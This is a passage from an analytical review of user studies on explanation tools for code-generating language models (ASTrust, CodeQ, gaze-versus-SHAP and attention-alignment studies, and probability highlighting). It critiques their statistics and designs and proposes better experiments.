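Palacio and colleagues invited 50 people to take part. Of these, 27 completed a survey, and the researchers removed three low-quality responses, leaving 24. All participants had some background in machine learning, and about 81% were familiar with syntax trees. Each person saw four incomplete Python functions, with completions by GPT-Neo-1.3B, in one of four versions:

- **Control:** the code without any explanation.
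- **Token sequence:** the tokens in a row, each with its probability.
- **Partial tree:** a syntax tree with scores for the generated code only.
- **Complete tree:** a syntax tree with scores for the prompt and the generated code.

After a pilot with ten people, the group added the token sequence as a simpler display to compare with the trees. The table gives the main results for the three explanations.

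| Response | Token sequence | Partial tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| information useful or slightly useful | 75% | 68% | 62.5% |
| visualization useful | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| easy to read and use | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |
| model not reliable | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| model highly reliable | 29% | 0% | 0% |

The results don't support the paper's summary that tree visualizations "were viewed most favorably among explanation types". The token sequence did best on both questions about usefulness. The partial tree was the easiest to read and the least complex, but the complete tree did worst on both measures.

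These preferences come from very few people. The percentages fit groups of seven for the sequence, seven for the partial tree and six for the complete tree, which would leave four in the control group. One person's answer therefore changes a result by 14 to 17 percentage points.

The paper also combines the ratings of the two trees into a single score, with 67% finding the information useful or slightly useful. The percentages imply 34 positive ratings out of 52, or 65%. The weighting behind the combined score seems wrong. It gives 43.57% for "useful" alone, but the partial tree had 39.29% and the complete tree 41.66%, and an average can't be higher than both.

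Eight of the 13 people who saw a tree called the model unreliable, compared with three of the seven who saw the sequence. If the display made no difference, randomly dividing these 20 people into groups of 13 and seven would still put three or fewer of the 11 doubters in the smaller group about 37% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the survey needed correct code

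All four tasks contained an error, such as an undefined variable or a missing colon. Palacio and colleagues therefore consider an explanation more valuable when it leads more people to distrust the model. By this standard, a display that made people distrust everything, including correct code, would get a perfect score.

Suppose reviewers use two displays to judge ten faulty functions and ten correct ones:

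| | Faulty functions rejected | Correct functions rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Display B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Display A helps reviewers tell good code from bad, while Display B only makes them more suspicious of all code, leaving their accuracy no better than chance. A study that included only faulty functions would not show this difference, because reviewers would flag 8 out of 10 with either display.

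ASTrust's trees are likely to make people suspicious of code in general, because GPT-Neo-1.3B gives low probabilities to correct code too. In the dataset study, its overall score on human-written code was 0.59, just below the 0.6 threshold for acceptable confidence. Its score for Natural Language, the category that includes variable names, was 0.43. So even the tree for a flawless function would contain many low scores.

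Participants also had to explain why the model had made its mistakes. The control group often blamed the training data, suggesting, for example, that the model had not seen enough cases of `=` and `==`. Those who saw probabilities often pointed to the low values. Palacio and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations gave people insight, but citing a low probability shown beside a symbol only repeats what was on the screen. A better measure would be how many people in each group found the error, which the paper doesn't report.

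The comments on the design are more informative. People liked the colours and the score beside each token, but disliked seeing scores for white space and punctuation. Some thought the partial tree left out important details, while others found the complete tree overwhelming, though the largest in the survey had only 117 nodes. They suggested letting users collapse branches. The survey did not test the ten syntax categories or the scores for whole datasets, so it can't show whether those help anyone. The paper calls the study preliminary and says that ASTrust needs extensive evaluation in industry.

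### CodeQ's survey

Khati and colleagues contacted 86 people and kept 37 responses, from 22 students and 15 researchers. Participants first judged whether each of ten outputs (five Python completions and five Java tests) was correct. They also picked the input tokens they thought were responsible for selected parts of the output. They then rated CodeQ's explanations of the same outputs.

| Statement about CodeQ | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
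|---|---|---|---|
| useful for fine-tuning a model | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| useful for interpreting a model's output | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| useful for inferring causal relationships | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| useful for choosing training and test data | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| useful for debugging a model | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| tree view informative (Python) | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| tree view easy to read (Python) | 52% | 27% | 21% |
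| context view informative (Java) | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| context view easy to read (Java) | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Participants rated CodeQ's usefulness highly, but they were guessing how much it would help with fine-tuning or debugging a model, because nobody did either during the study. The 81% for causal relationships also reflects participants' opinions of the method, which can't establish that the selected tokens caused the output.

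The study had no comparison method, as the paper acknowledges. The survey of FeatureSHAP, also with 37 people, had none either. Khati and colleagues respond that several participants praised the categories and found token-level methods too detailed. But the participants did not rate a token-level explanation of the same outputs, so it is unclear how strongly they preferred the categories, or whether a much simpler display would have done as well.

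Unlike ASTrust's survey, this one included correct code, with two correct outputs and eight incorrect ones. Participants judged whether the code was correct before they saw any explanation, but the paper describes no second judgement afterwards. A second judgement would have shown how often CodeQ led people to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. According to the paper, CodeQ helps people calibrate their trust, meaning that they trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, but only a comparison of judgements before and after the explanations could show that. Even with that comparison, two correct outputs would be too few to measure how often the explanations made people reject correct code.

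Khati and colleagues advise caution about any claim that CodeQ helps in real work, because they did not test it in a development workflow.

### Overlap with the tokens people chose

Khati and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare CodeQ's rationales with people's choices. For example, if a programmer explains `charac` by picking `character`, `letter` and `if`, while CodeQ picks `character`, `count`, `=`, `:` and a newline, they share one of seven distinct tokens, so the similarity is 1/7, or 0.14. The average similarity in the study was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation.

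These values depend heavily on the sizes of the two sets. If a person picks three tokens and CodeQ picks 12, the highest possible similarity is 0.25, even when CodeQ finds all three. The values also depend on the length of the prompt, because random choices overlap more often in a short prompt. For a person who picks four tokens and a method that picks seven at random, the expected similarity is about 0.03 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.16 in a prompt of 20. A value of 0.074 is therefore better than chance in the long prompt but worse than chance in the short one. Without a random baseline, the higher value for tests does not prove that CodeQ was closer to human reasoning there.

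Khati and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that the model reasons differently from developers. That may be true, but the overlap could also be low because CodeQ describes the model inaccurately. For instance, it may include tokens that matter only because its search runs the model on fragments of code.

The people and the greedy search may also have selected words by different rules. If `character` appears twice, the search may pick only one occurrence, while a person might pick the other, both, or the entire line. People may also have picked the words a programmer would need to write the code, rather than the words the model used.

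Comparing the participants' choices with one another would help interpret the 0.074 figure. If two programmers' choices had an average similarity of only 0.1, then 0.074 would be close to the level of agreement between people. An average of 0.6 would make the gap much harder to dismiss.

When participants saw CodeQ's rationales, 53.6% agreed with them for code completion and 62% for tests. Many people accepted explanations that had little in common with their own. They may have recognised a reasonable alternative, or accepted an explanation because it looked technical. Adding a few random sets of tokens to the survey would show which is more likely.

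### Where programmers look

Eye tracking records what people look at, so they don't need to be able to say which tokens matter. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote summaries of them. For 68 methods, the study measured how often and for how long the programmers' eyes rested on each token of the syntax tree, excluding brackets and semicolons.

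They then had models summarize the same methods and used SHAP to estimate how much each code token affected each word of the summary. A token's score was the sum of the absolute values of its effects. When a name consisted of several fragments, they averaged the fragments' scores. The models were GPT-4, StarCoder, Code Llama, the older NeuralCodeSum, and GPT-3.5 with and without examples of human summaries.

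The study found no general relation between SHAP scores and gaze. For any pairing of a model with a gaze measure, at most 22% of the methods had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 85% when the SHAP scores of two models were compared with each other. Where gaze and SHAP scores correlated significantly, the average correlation for each pairing ranged from −0.33 to 0.01.

Most of the individual correlations in this group were close to either 0.5 or −0.5, and Li and colleagues conclude that the relation varies a great deal from one method to another. But weak correlations are rarely significant in short pieces of code, so leaving out the non-significant ones would create much of the gap between these values anyway.

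The study also found no significant correlation between how closely a model's focus matched people's and how an expert rated its summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness or readability. The analysis again used only the significant cases, which, judging from the published p-values, were about 48 of the 408 combinations of model and method. With so few cases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relation.

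Li and colleagues offer three interpretations: SHAP may be a poor measure of what a model uses for this task, measuring this may require access to the model's internals, or models and people may summarize code differently. Gaze also has limits, because long or frequent fixations are a sign of mental effort. A programmer may spend a long time on a confusing expression that the summary leaves out, and only glance at the method's name even though the summary depends on it. SHAP measures something different, the effect of hiding a token.

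The close agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the architecture that all six share, but it may also come from using the same method to produce all the scores. The method hides tokens, and if hiding a token badly breaks the code, that might disturb every model.

The study also grouped the tokens into 18 categories. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and names defined elsewhere. Their reliance on comments makes sense, since comments may already contain much of the summary. Li and colleagues compared the models' and people's shares of focus within each category, so common categories did not stand out merely because they had more tokens. This avoids the main problem with CodeQ's frequency counts.

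### Which words programmers consider important

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the attention of models and programmers in code generation. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 Python task descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP. On average, they marked seven of the roughly 30 words in a description. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the larger set, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, they had first settled on four kinds of important words, which would have made agreement easier.

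The researchers compared these words with the words six models focused on, using 12 ways of measuring focus. BERT masking matched the human labels best. It replaces each word with a likely alternative from a second language model, has the code model write the program again, and measures how much the program changes. Even with this method, agreement stayed below 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Kou and colleagues conclude that the models do not reason about programming tasks as people do.

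The results also show that a model can match people's focus more closely yet write worse programs. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks on the first attempt, but the five words that BERT masking ranked as most important for it had an agreement of only 0.04 with the labels. CodeParrot solved 3.6% of the tasks and had an agreement of 0.29. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a reasoning strategy of their own. But when they used SHAP on the top ten words, GPT-4 had the highest agreement of the six models, 0.20, though the others were close behind. GPT-4's unusual focus may therefore result from how focus was measured.

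They also looked for causes of errors in 211 incorrect programs and report that the model's focus could explain the errors in 57 of them, or 27%. In 32 of these cases, the model had given too little attention to an important word or phrase. For example, one task was to compute the nth power of every element in a list, but the model gave little attention to the phrase "individual elements" and wrote code for a single element.

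In the other 25 cases, the model focused on the right word but misinterpreted it, so focus does not explain the error. For example, when prompted for the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics, it gave "bell" a high score but wrote a program for factorials. Without these cases, the share of errors explained by focus falls to 15%. For GPT-4, the share was much lower even by the original count, at three of 39 errors.

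The researchers examined the scores only for programs they already knew were wrong. A model may often give a low score to an important word and still write correct code. To find out whether low scores help predict errors, someone would have to compare how often they occur in correct and incorrect programs, without knowing which is which.

Kou and colleagues also showed three kinds of highlighting to 22 computer science students. Each version highlighted the ten words in the task description that scored highest according to SHAP, gradients or attention weights. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated SHAP 5.13 for matching their own focus, compared with 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for attention. They also thought SHAP best explained the model's success or failure. But for the model in the study, CodeGen-2.7B, SHAP's top ten words had agreed less with the programmers' labels than those from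 gradients (0.17 compared with 0.31). People's ratings can therefore differ from the overlap scores, although the students saw only eight tasks and the scores cover all 1,138.

Fourteen of the 22 students still lacked confidence in the model after seeing the highlights. Their doubt was sensible, since CodeGen-2.7B solved only 24% of the tasks. Some students wanted to know which words in the description led to which parts of the code. CodeQ is meant to show such links, but the study did not include it.

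### Highlighting uncertain code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on confidence scores because it measured what programmers did. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three programs that contained errors, with ten minutes for each program. The programs were written by Codex, a code model from OpenAI.

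Each person worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights from the researchers' edit model. To build that model, they had six other programmers correct each of the same three programs. It highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

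| | No highlights | Low probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low probabilities gave no measurable benefit over plain code. People were significantly faster with the edit model than with the probability highlights. They were also about 40 seconds faster with it than with plain code, but that difference fell just short of significance. The differences in unit tests passed were not significant either. Both results are harder to interpret because most people with plain code or probability highlights had not finished by the time limit.

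The probability highlights often marked places where several continuations were plausible, such as the start of a loop, a comparison operator or a new variable name, but they missed several obvious errors. In one program, Codex wrote Ruby-like code that included the word `end`, which is not valid in Python. Codex gave `end` a high probability because it fit the Ruby-like code before it, so the word was not highlighted. Participants complained that there were too many highlights and that some marked correct code.

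The edit model's highlights came close to giving programmers the answer. In one task, it highlighted only an unnecessary `0`, and deleting that character was enough to pass all the tests. Its results show how much highlights can help when they mark the parts that need changing. A practical tool would have to predict those parts in programs that nobody has corrected yet, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of how programmers edit generated code.

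The study also separates the effect of a highlight from the effect of the error beneath it. Participants changed 64.7% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, but only 46.5% of the same tokens when they had no highlight, so the highlights themselves seem to have caused some of the edits. For the probability highlights, the difference was only about three percentage points (26.1% compared with 23.2%). This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people ignored highlights that did not point to a plausible problem.

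Good highlights may also make people stop too early. Deleting the unnecessary `0` passed the provided tests but left the program wrong in one unusual case. Three of nine people with edit-model highlights submitted that version, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. These rates are similar, but people with edit-model highlights submitted it sooner than those with none, after an average of 6.84 minutes rather than 7.53. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this a possible sign of over-reliance, though the numbers are too small to tell. People could also stop too early when the tests don't cover a security flaw.

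ASTrust uses the same kind of probabilities, so these results are a reason not to assume that its scores would help a reviewer. Grouping by syntax might reduce the clutter, but it would not lower the high probability that the model gives to a mistake such as `end`. Participants also strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, but ASTrust's trees print a number at each node. Participants did not want a single score for the whole program either, because it would not help them find the error. A display that shaded only the lowest-scoring statements might be a reasonable compromise. Researchers could test it by repeating this experiment with ASTrust as a fourth condition and including some correct programs.

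### From explanations to repairs

None of these studies passed its explanations to an automatic repair tool. Kou and colleagues suggest that analysing a model's focus could help locate and repair errors, and that developers could train models to focus on the same words as programmers by penalising any difference. Their results give some reason for doubt, since focus explained few of GPT-4's errors. A model that learned to match programmers' focus might give more weight to "bell" and still calculate a factorial.

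Khati and colleagues propose an extension for the code editor VS Code that would warn programmers when a variable name had strongly influenced the generated code, and suggest adding type hints or a clearer docstring. But names influence correct code too. Before programmers could rely on the warning, someone would have to show that code with the warning is wrong more often than code without it, and that following the advice improves the result.

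ASTrust could in principle give a repair tool a more specific instruction, which is to have a model rewrite only the lowest-scoring statement. For the counting function, this would work if the condition scored lowest, but would waste an attempt if an unusual but valid name did. Palacio and colleagues did not test this use.

An experiment would also need to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of trying again. Suppose a model repairs 30% of faulty programs in one attempt. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the share rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, without any explanation. A fair test would allow the same number of attempts in every condition and compare rewriting the part that the explanation selects, a random part of the same size, and the whole program. Hidden tests could show whether using the selected location led to more working repairs, and how often the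 tool broke programs that had been correct.
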